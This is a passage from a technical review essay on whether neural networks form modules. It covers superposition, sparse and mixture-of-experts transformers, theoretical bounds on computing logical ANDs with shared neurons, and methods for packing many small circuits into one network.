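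Perfect recovery is a strong assumption because it makes a combination that almost never occurs matter as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade accuracy against energy, it ignored very rare data points. Their theory also describes networks with enough neurons to make superposition unnecessary. The features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model are independent, so every combination of their extreme values occurs, and the theory would give each feature a dedicated neuron if there were enough neurons. The toy model packs the features together because it has too few dimensions.

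### Limits on activity and on connections

A hard limit on activity has a similar effect in a language model. Modern language models are transformers, in which layers of neurons alternate with attention layers that move information between tokens. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small transformer on children's stories. For each token, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer kept their activations, and the others went to zero.

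Another language model tested the neurons by describing what each one responded to, then using the description to guess which of 20 new examples would activate that neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5. The limited model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width, so width alone explains little of the improvement. However, the limited model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with equal performance. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of the limited layers, and each neuron in the imitation mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

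Clune and colleagues studied one such pressure, connection costs, in evolved networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied an extreme version to transformers trained on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quote mark to close a string. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of neurons and similar small units that can still do the task when every other unit is held at its average activation.

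The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model badly hurt performance on the task. A double dissociation would also require the deletion to leave performance on other tasks intact, and neither result shows whether it does.

Circuits that are small and easy to read can still be entangled with the rest of the network. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quote mark opened the string, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies the type of quote to the place where the string has to close. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so most of these serve something else. A circuit that tracks nested brackets is even less isolated, since its six main units have 283 connections to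 the rest of the network.

Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other jobs, although much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may always be worthwhile, or that their models were too narrow. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the models worse at predicting code, but widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. The method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability, and it has not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that both problems remain.

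Later work supports the result for single weights but casts doubt on the circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an identifiable role, far more than in an ordinary model. The essay *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly replicated the smaller circuits, with a weaker effect on one of its three tasks, but found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. For example, it found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some units also represented one thing in the isolated circuit and something else in the full model. The essay attributes these problems to the search and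 leaves open whether the training method works. Still, if a search can find a small circuit for a task the model never learned, a circuit's small size is weak evidence that the model performs the task in a separate part.

### Wider layers

If neurons are shared because a layer has too few dimensions, wider layers should reduce sharing, unless there are always more useful features to fill the extra dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, using weight decay to control how much of it developed. With strong weight decay, the network stored about one feature per dimension and dropped the rarest ones. Without weight decay, or with a term that pushed the feature vectors towards length 1, it stored many more features than dimensions. Weight decay therefore reduced superposition by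 leaving features out rather than by giving them their own neurons.

With strong superposition, the loss fell in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, as long as feature frequencies were not too uneven. The reason is geometric. Among $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt m$ when there are many more directions than dimensions. Errors from interference grow with the square of the overlap, so they shrink as $1/m$. Doubling the width halves the error, but the features still share dimensions.

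Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91\pm0.04}$, close to the prediction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites two later sets of language-model experiments that support the same scaling. But larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate.

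The exponent describes the loss of whole models, but Liu and colleagues measured overlap directly only in the output head, the last matrix, which scores every possible next token. They treated each token as a feature and found that the average squared overlap between token directions also fell roughly as $1/m$. Overlap is unavoidable there because 50,000 token directions cannot all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions. These measurements therefore provide little evidence about whether unrelated jobs share neurons inside the network.

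The toy networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same width. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. Anyone who wants dedicated neurons for interpretability would be working against this incentive.

Evidence from hidden neurons suggests that as networks grow, they gain dedicated neurons but gain even more shared ones. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted "Rosetta Neurons", whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in an independently trained model. Across the language models they studied, the total number of neurons grew 50-fold, from about 40,000 to 2 million. The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of that total, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. This is a 7- to 15-fold increase, so Rosetta Neurons became a smaller share of the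 network.

Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons remained mixed. One in a model with 6.9 billion parameters could pick out JavaScript almost perfectly from code in several languages. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a budget much like the capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues. If a few features matter a lot and the many others matter progressively less, a larger budget provides dedicated neurons for somewhat more of the important features and leaves the rest in superposition. Their count can miss dedicated neurons, because a neuron for a feature that only one model learned would have no match in other models.

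Width also affects what a network retains during training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied a linear network that learns many tasks through one shared hidden layer. At its optimum, a layer of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the greatest utility, defined as the frequency of a feature's task multiplied by the feature's contribution to that task. When a rare task appeared, narrow networks learned a little of it, then lost it as the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it the next time. The feature directions in this model are perpendicular, so the results show competition for limited capacity, not the effects of superposition. This competition still resembles the damage described in the selection argument, where a repair in one part of a tangled system undoes work in another, and here width reduces it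 without any penalty on connections.

### Built-in routing

Designers can also build some of the separation into the network. A mixture-of-experts model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do not run for that token. This has become the dominant design for large language models.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, gave a toy network 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, which they either kept together or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Each dimension held fewer features as the number of experts increased. Features that the router sends to different experts cannot interfere with each other. Routing also removes much of the reason to share neurons. An ordinary network computes the activation of a dedicated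 neuron on every input, even if its feature is rare, while a router can skip the neuron when the feature is absent.

The ordinary network still had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the ordinary network used superposition to represent more features in total than the divided networks did. The divided networks' representations were therefore cleaner partly because they contained fewer features.

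Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested trained language models with sparse probes, the method Gurnee and colleagues had used on Pythia. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, a single neuron in an expert of a mixture-of-experts model usually indicated a concept better than any single neuron in a comparable ordinary model. The advantage was larger in models that send each token to a smaller fraction of their experts. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion parameters per token did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses 7 billion, so total size doesn't explain the result.

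The comparison favours the experts in two ways. The researchers probed each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which makes each concept easier to separate from everything else, and they reported the best expert in each model. Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons also looked nearly perfect until tests on a wider range of text revealed their other uses. Using only routed tokens is partly fair, though, because an expert has no effect on tokens it doesn't receive. Korznikov and colleagues cite other work that found units in these models to be polysemantic, but those units could still be less polysemantic than ordinary neurons.

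An expert may be a useful module even if its neurons are shared between features. Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts automatically and concluded that they specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects. If so, features that share a neuron inside an expert may well serve the same operation, and routing limits how much different operations share neurons.

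### The basis in which selection acts

Limits on activations or connections apply to individual neurons and weights, so it's unsurprising that they affect what individual neurons do. Penalizing energy use doesn't have this effect on its own. If Dorrell and colleagues allowed negative activations, neither design in the table would need a bias, and the separate and mixed designs would use the same energy. The ban on negative values is what distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The selection argument similarly relies on an unstated assumption about how a system can change.

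In the evolved networks, mutation changed individual connections. Suppose the two-neuron network that copies $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$ must now output $y_1 = 2x_1$ instead. If each hidden neuron carries one input, doubling one weight solves the new task. If the neurons carry $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, the best change to any single weight removes only half of the squared error (assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance), because one input leaks into the other's output. Mutation therefore favours the version with separate neurons.

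Gradient descent changes all the weights at once. In the mixed network, it changes both of the weights leading into $y_1$ by the same amount, and the leaks cancel. This holds for any linear hidden layer. Write the layer as $h=Ax$ and the output as $y=Bh$, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $BA$. The gradients for the two matrices are

$$\nabla_A L=B^{\top}G,\qquad \nabla_B L=GA^{\top}$$

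Rotating the hidden space by a matrix $R$ replaces $A$ with $RA$ and $B$ with $BR^{\top}$. The gradients become $RB^{\top}G$ and $GA^{\top}R^{\top}$, which are rotated copies of the originals. The original and rotated networks therefore take equivalent steps and compute the same function throughout training, so plain gradient descent cannot favour whichever has separate neurons.

Weight decay cannot favour dedicated neurons either, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights. In the two-neuron example, that sum is 2 per layer in both versions. The separate version has 2 connections per layer and the mixed one has 4, so a penalty on the number of connections does distinguish them. This helps explain why Clune and colleagues and Gao and colleagues could produce structure among neurons by limiting connections.

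Ordinary training can single out neurons through the optimizer as well as through the privileged basis that a ReLU creates. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Its first step changes every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so a gradient of $(1,0)$ gives a step in the direction $(1,0)$ and a gradient of $(3,1)$ gives one in the direction $(1,1)$. If the space is rotated, these steps do not simply rotate with it. Adam can therefore treat the neuron axes differently from other directions even in a linear layer, but this does not guarantee that features will line up with those axes.

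Some evidence suggests that neurons in ordinary language models are more than arbitrary axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons between attention layers give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and used those neurons to trace circuits. A sparse description needs only a few neurons at a time, but each of them can still have several unrelated uses on other inputs.

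Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, proposed that the advantages usually attributed to modularity come from an alignment between the ways an organism can vary and the changes that selection favours. Modularity can make this alignment easier to achieve, but it isn't sufficient. For neural networks, this implies that separate neurons help only if training has to change neurons or connections one at a time. Gradient descent can change a combination of many weights as easily as a single one, so the useful parts could be directions that cut across all the neurons. Success in evolving modules made of neurons is therefore only a weak reason to expect them in trained language models. Finding mixed neurons in those models also does little to rule out other kinds of modules.

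Huang and colleagues added a rare comparison task to the training text of language models and identified the neurons whose weights had the largest gradients for it. They then compared the directions in which the task and ordinary text would change those weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged less than 0.0001. The larger model could therefore learn from ordinary text with little effect on the rare task, even in the neurons most important to it. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because a neuron in a wider model has more weights, and random directions in a larger space are closer to perpendicular.

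## Computing with shared neurons

The toy model in which Elhage and colleagues found superposition only has to store features and reconstruct them. A useful network also has to compute new features from existing ones, for example by recognising a dog from fur, a snout and a tail. A network could store features in superposition but move them onto dedicated neurons for computation, in which case the objection to modularity would apply only to storage. The alternative is computation in superposition, in which a layer uses shared neurons to compute more functions of its features than it has neurons.

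### Absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested for this by changing the task so that features ranged from −1 to 1 and the network had to output the absolute value of each. Two neurons per feature can do this exactly, because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and a network with three features and six neurons learned that solution. The researchers then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features this way. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before it.

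When features were present on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. The task requires the hidden ReLUs, so the network was computing with these shared neurons.

In one network with only a little superposition, Elhage and colleagues traced how two neurons limited the interference. In a simplified version, the first neuron receives $2x_1-\tfrac12x_2$ and sends its activation to the output for $|x_1|$ with weight ½ and to the output for $|x_2|$ with weight 2. When $x_1=0$ and $x_2=-1$, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the second output but wrongly adds ¼ to the first. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second.

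Most of the interference therefore runs in one direction, and another neuron cancels it. That neuron activates when $x_1$ is positive and lowers the second output by at least as much as the first neuron raised it. The total is then zero or negative, so a ReLU on the output returns zero. The cancellation can also erase a correct value of $|x_2|$ when both features are present, but this matters little if they rarely occur together.

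In the simplified version, the cancelling neuron never responds to $x_2$, but the second output would be badly wrong without that neuron. A list of the features each neuron responds to would not show this dependence.

### Every pairwise AND

This experiment does not show how far such sharing can go. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In their task, each of $n$ features is either on (1) or off (0), and only a few are on at once. The network has to compute the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. Using a separate neuron for each pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ neurons, about 500,000 for 1,000 features.

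Their construction needs far fewer neurons when $n$ is large enough. Each neuron connects to a random selection of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so its activation is one less than the number of its features that are on, or zero if none are. The AND of two features can be read by averaging the activations of the neurons that connect to both.

A case with seven features and seven neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its connections are chosen by design rather than at random, so that every pair of features shares exactly two neurons.

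| Neuron | Features it connects to |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| E | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| F | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| G | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Suppose features 1 and 2 are on. Neurons A and B connect to both features and have an activation of 1, while the other five neurons are at 0. The readout for "1 and 2" averages A and B, which gives 1. The readout for "1 and 4" averages A and C, which gives ½, and the readout for "3 and 6" averages C and F, which gives 0. Of the 20 readouts that should be 0, ten are ½ and ten are 0, so a threshold of ¾ identifies the right pair. The same holds whichever two features are on. Seven neurons therefore compute 21 ANDs without error, and each neuron contributes to six of them.

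This network can give wrong readouts when three features are active. If features 1, 2 and 3 are on, A and C both have an activation of 1, so the readout for "1 and 4" is 1 even though feature 4 is off.

Larger networks can tolerate more active features because each readout averages over more neurons. In a layer of $m$ neurons, Hänni and colleagues make each connection with probability $q=\log^2 n/\sqrt m$. On average, $mq^2=\log^4 n$ neurons connect to a given pair of features, and $mq^3$ connect to that pair and a given third feature. If one feature of the pair is on together with an unrelated feature, about a fraction $q$ of the neurons in the readout activate by mistake. This fraction shrinks as the layer gets wider. For a fixed limit on the number of active features, the researchers bound the total error by a multiple of $\log^4 n/\sqrt m$. Every AND is then readable to within an error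 of $\varepsilon$ at a width of order

$$m\sim\frac{\log^8 n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This assumes that each feature reaches the layer on its own input line. In a real network, the features are probably in superposition already, so a neuron cannot connect to feature 4 without also picking up a little of many others. Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can still compute every AND, but the width now grows as $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$, times some power of $\log n$.

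Errors can also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with layers that reduce errors in the features, and they sketch a proof that such a network can carry out long computations on $n$ features with a width of roughly $n^{2/3}$. They also note that small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output, which they consider weak evidence that trained models correct errors too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later perturbation experiments that point to error correction for specific features in large language models.

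### What the widths mean for real networks

$\log^8 n$ grows much more slowly than $n^2/2$, but this saves neurons only when $n$ is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, with logarithms to base 2, $\log^8 n$ is about 25 billion. With an allowed error of 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per AND.

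The recipe also fails at realistic widths. For a million features and 10,000 neurons, it requires a connection probability $q$ of about 4 with logarithms to base 2, or 1.9 with natural logarithms, and a probability cannot exceed 1. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how many functions a layer in an actual language model computes. A layer of 10,000 neurons may still be able to compute many ANDs, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the width needed and better constructions may exist.

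The construction also requires features that are sparse and either on or off. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

### Computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the size of networks that compute in superposition. A layer can represent $d'$ on-or-off features, with only a few on at once, in a width of only order $\log d'$ by storing them along nearly perpendicular directions. But a network that can compute any given set of $d'$ features from a suitable family needs at least on the order of $d'\log d'$ bits of parameters. With a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, its width must therefore be at least of order $\sqrt{d'\log d'}$.

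The proof relies on counting, which is easiest to follow for permutations. A network receives $d'$ features and has to output them in a different order. A single architecture must be able to produce every order, with only the parameters changing. There are $d'!$ orders and each one needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits, or roughly $d'\log_2 d'$. For a million features, $\log_2(d'!)$ is about 18.5 million bits, and a single square layer with 8-bit weights would need at least about 1,500 neurons to hold them.

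A similar argument applies to a network that must be able to compute any list of $d'$ pairwise ANDs. The minimum is of the same order even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction, below half, of a chosen set of inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that do both tasks exactly with on the order of $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ neurons, which is close to the minimum. A layer of $m$ neurons can therefore compute up to roughly $m^2/\log m$ features from these families, which is far more than one per neuron but far fewer than the layer can store.

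These bounds apply to families of functions, and a single function from a family may need a much smaller network. For example, leaving the features in their original order takes almost no information to specify. The task of Hänni and colleagues is also a single function, since it always includes every pair. It has about $n^2/2$ outputs, and an arbitrary list of that length would need a width greater than order $n$, yet their construction needs only about $\sqrt n$. The results don't conflict, because their layer doesn't have to specify which pairs to compute. The readout selects the pair, and their width does not count the readout's weights.

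A trained language model also computes one particular function, so Adler and Shavit's limit applies to it only to the extent that what it has learned is as arbitrary as a random list of pairs. A model that has memorised many unrelated facts may come close to being that arbitrary, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Trained networks that compute ANDs

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for something like Adler and Shavit's construction in small networks trained by gradient descent. Most of these networks had one hidden layer and learned logical formulas, such as "features 3 and 6 are both on, or features 2 and 4 are both on".

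Adler and colleagues found that a trained network tends to give each AND a small group of neurons, called a code. Both of the AND's inputs connect to every neuron in the group, and each neuron computes its own version of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+x_j-b)$. Groups for different ANDs share neurons, but two groups rarely share many. The researchers could find these codes from the signs of the weights alone. The codes appeared far more often than chance would predict and formed gradually during training. When a formula had too many ANDs for the codes to fit, accuracy broke down, and the networks did not seem to have another method.

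Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the task of Hänni and colleagues and found a quite different solution. The main experiments used 100 features, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron connected to every feature, rather than to just a few, and each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the connections and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features, there are therefore four types of neuron. The table gives their activations with a bias of 0.05 and no other features on.

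| Features on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying the result by four gives 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the others, which is the AND of the two features. Other active features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons of each type. Different combinations of the columns give other logical functions of the two features.

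Every neuron in this network contributes to every AND. Newgas found no separate circuits even in a network with as many neurons as pairs, where each AND could have had its own neuron and been computed without error. So a shortage of neurons is not the only reason computations share them.

The two studies have different implications for modularity at the level of neurons. In the networks of Adler and colleagues, each AND has a small, identifiable group of neurons, although the groups overlap. In Newgas's networks, the smallest group that computes an AND in full is the whole layer. The tasks also differed, since Newgas's networks had to make the AND of every pair readable at once, while most of Adler and colleagues' had to output the value of a single formula.

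### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues built a network that seemed to be a clean example of computation in superposition. They built it to test attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method of splitting a network's weights into parts. The network received 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 and had to output $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each one, using only 50 ReLU neurons. A residual connection carried $x$ around the neurons, so they seemed to have to compute only the 100 ReLU functions.

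Without sharing neurons, the network could compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. A feature that is present is positive half the time, and the average of $x^2$ is then ⅓, so ignoring the feature gives an average squared error of ⅙. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is $\tfrac1{12}\approx0.083$. The trained network had a lower error and handled all the features about equally well. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

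Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the bypass. Braun and colleagues had represented the features as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and read them back along the same directions. Random directions overlap slightly, so the bypass returned each feature with small leaks from the other 99. The neurons had to correct these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs, so their real target was

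$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^{\top}W_E$$

where the columns of $W_E$ are the random directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $Mx$ mixes other features into the target for each feature.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied $M$ directly. With $M=0$ and sparse inputs, the network did no better than the solution that ignores half the features. With random mixing matrices it did better again, and its advantage grew with the size of the entries up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a shared solution that would also work without it, the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to that of the solution that ignores half the features.

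Oddly, an extra demand on the neurons lowered the loss, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain why. They found that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions associated with the largest components of the mixing. A network they built by hand from $M$ alone reproduced part of the advantage. So the trained network's lower-than-expected loss does not show that 50 neurons can compute 100 ReLUs.

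In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both earlier papers, removed the bypass, so that the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. With the usual squared-error loss, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. The same happened with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8.

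They measured the difference by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, this ratio is 1. The squared-error networks had a ratio of 0.999. For the higher exponents it was between 0.028 and 0.046.

The network trained on fourth powers uses a code similar to the ones Adler and colleagues found. Each feature connects to a group of five to seven neurons with weights of about 0.34, and to the other neurons with weights close to −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these groups. To check that the groups identify the features, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was the strongest.

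A simplified network with the same groups but only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 26 to 28 times for the solutions without sharing. This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison of losses because it includes an explanation of how the shared neurons compute the outputs. When a single feature is on, though, the network returns only about 81% of the correct value. Scaling down every output this way also reduces the leaks into the outputs of features that are off.

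Which features share a neuron seems nearly arbitrary. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned groups with groups designed to overlap as little as possible, the simplified network did equally well. Removing one feature's five or six neurons would also damage many other features. Each neuron is shared with about ten other features, so the removal could affect up to about 55 of the other 99, most of which would lose one neuron. It would therefore be hard to obtain a double dissociation between two individual functions by removing neurons in this network, even though the 100 functions are unrelated.

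### How the loss affects sharing

The exponent matters because the two solutions make different kinds of errors. A network that ignores a feature makes one large error whenever that feature is present, while a network that shares neurons makes small errors on many outputs. If the errors are squared, one error of size 1 adds 1 to the loss and ten errors of size 0.4 add 1.6, so the single large error is better. If they are raised to the fourth power, the totals are 1 and 0.256, so the ten small errors are better.

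This result is a problem for the selection argument. The task consists of 100 independent jobs, which is about as separable as an environment can be. Yet changing only the exponent, with the same task and architecture, produced a network with shared neurons instead of dedicated ones. The structure of the environment therefore cannot by itself determine whether neurons specialise. The network with dedicated neurons was modular, but it managed only half of the jobs.

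Squared error does not always favour dedicated neurons. Elhage and colleagues used it in the absolute-value experiment, and their networks shared neurons when features were sparse. Those networks had a ReLU on each output that could remove small leaks, while the outputs in the compressed-computation network are linear. This may explain the difference, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Newgas also used a loss based on squared errors, but gave extra weight to the rare cases where one or both features of a pair were on. Small errors on the many inactive pairs therefore counted for less, which also favours sharing.

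Language models usually train on a different loss, which is based on the probability they assign to the correct next token and does not directly score the outputs of their hidden layers. These experiments therefore don't show which solution a language model would learn. The evidence for larger networks of this kind is also limited. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained one with 1,000 features and 500 neurons and found that its errors were spread almost as evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

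### Random networks also make ANDs readable

Hänni and colleagues proved that if a layer is wide enough and has random weights and no biases, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features to within a small error. Training a linear probe to read the AND of two features from a language model's activations is therefore not a reliable way to look for shared computation, since the probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing.

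The readout adds the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights come from a standard normal distribution and no other features are on. If only one feature is on, both kinds of neuron have an average activation of about 0.40, so the averages cancel. If both are on, the average is about 0.80 for neurons with matching signs and 0.33 for the others. The difference, suitably scaled, gives the AND of the two features.

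Training did not produce this AND, and later layers may never use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Samuel Marks found that probes can read the exclusive OR (one or the other but not both) of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has a part dedicated to computing the function. For example, when ten or more features were on at once and there were few neurons, some of Newgas's networks left their first-layer weights at their random starting values and relied entirely on the trained readout.

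## Packing many small networks into one

Computing an AND takes a single layer of neurons. Most tasks take several layers, each using the previous layer's results, so a module is more like a small network than a logic gate. If many small networks could run inside a larger one without any of them having its own neurons, the larger network would be made of modules that share all their neurons. The objection to modularity would then fail, because it depends on each module needing its own neurons.

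In 2024, researchers sketched a method for building such a network by hand. They corrected it in 2025, and *Rotations in superposition* reports a test of the corrected version.

### Sharing out the neurons

The method puts $T$ small networks, called circuits, into one large network with the same number of layers. Each circuit has $d$ neurons per layer, and the large network has $D$. If every circuit had its own neurons, only $D/d$ circuits would fit. More can fit if only a few circuits, $z$ of them, are active on any input while the rest receive zeros, and if small errors in their inputs don't activate the inactive ones.

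Suppose each circuit has 10 neurons per layer and the large network has 10,000. If every circuit had its own neurons, only 1,000 circuits would fit, but we want to fit 10,000. The method divides each layer into 10 blocks of 1,000 neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes in the first block, the second neuron in the second block, and so on. Within a block, several neurons, say five, act as copies of each circuit's neuron, and the next layer reads their average. A circuit then uses 50 neurons in each layer, and each neuron belongs to 50 circuits on average. No two circuits share more than one neuron in any block, and the arrangement changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

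In the basic version, the weights between two layers are a sum with one term for each circuit:

$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t\,w_t\,U_t$$

Here $U_t$ reads circuit $t$'s values by averaging their copies, $w_t$ is the circuit's small weight matrix, and $E_t$ writes the results to the circuit's neurons in the next layer.

Deleting one circuit's 50 neurons from a layer stops that circuit, but about 245 others lose one of the five copies of each of their neurons. Subtracting the circuit's term from the weights in every layer also stops it, and leaves the others as accurate as before or slightly more so, because they receive less interference. Any two circuits therefore pass the double dissociation test when we remove their terms from the weights, but the result is less clear when we remove neurons.

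### How errors spread

Suppose one circuit is active, with activations of about 1. Each of the 245 circuits that share neurons with it takes the average of five copies. The active circuit has switched on one of those copies, so the average is about 0.2 instead of 0. The other inactive circuits get 0. The mean squared error over all inactive circuits is about 0.001, or $zd/D$ in general.

In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits act on these errors as if they were real inputs. If all the results got through, the typical error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, which is about 3.2 in this example. The second condition prevents this, because the ReLUs of an inactive circuit stay at zero when its inputs are small. But the neurons that the active circuit uses have to let its signal through, and they let errors from inactive circuits through too. The active circuit's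 mean squared error after layer $l$ is therefore about

$$(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}$$

With one active circuit, the mean squared error is 0.01 after the second layer and 0.1 after the eleventh, where the typical error is about a third of the signal. Errors in the inactive circuits do not build up, because the ReLUs remove them in every layer.

The 2024 version let circuits overlap at random. Its error estimate was right for a single layer, but errors in that design grow too much from one layer to the next. The main conclusion still held after the correction. For every circuit to work, not just the average one, the number of circuits has to stay below roughly $D^2/(z^2d^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

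This limit depends on the number of weights, so packing can save neurons but cannot store more independent computations than the weights can specify. If 1,000 circuits had their own neurons, they would use 100 weights each between two layers, or 100,000 in total. Two layers of 10,000 neurons each have 100 million possible connections between them, so 99.9% of these would be zero. Packing can use those connections for more circuits, up to about a million, whose own weights would also total 100 million. Adler and Shavit proved a similar limit on parameters for networks that have to compute arbitrary lists of functions.

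Packing circuits this way also uses many connections. In the example, each weight in a circuit becomes 25 connections, because each of the five copies of one neuron connects to all five copies of another. A penalty on connections like the one Clune and colleagues used would discourage this packing, but a shortage of neurons would favor it.

### A test with rotations

*Rotations in superposition* packed 557 circuits, each with four neurons per layer, into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. The network could fit only 250 such circuits if they shared no neurons. Each circuit neuron had six copies in the network. Each active circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector of length 1 five times in a row by its own randomly chosen angle.

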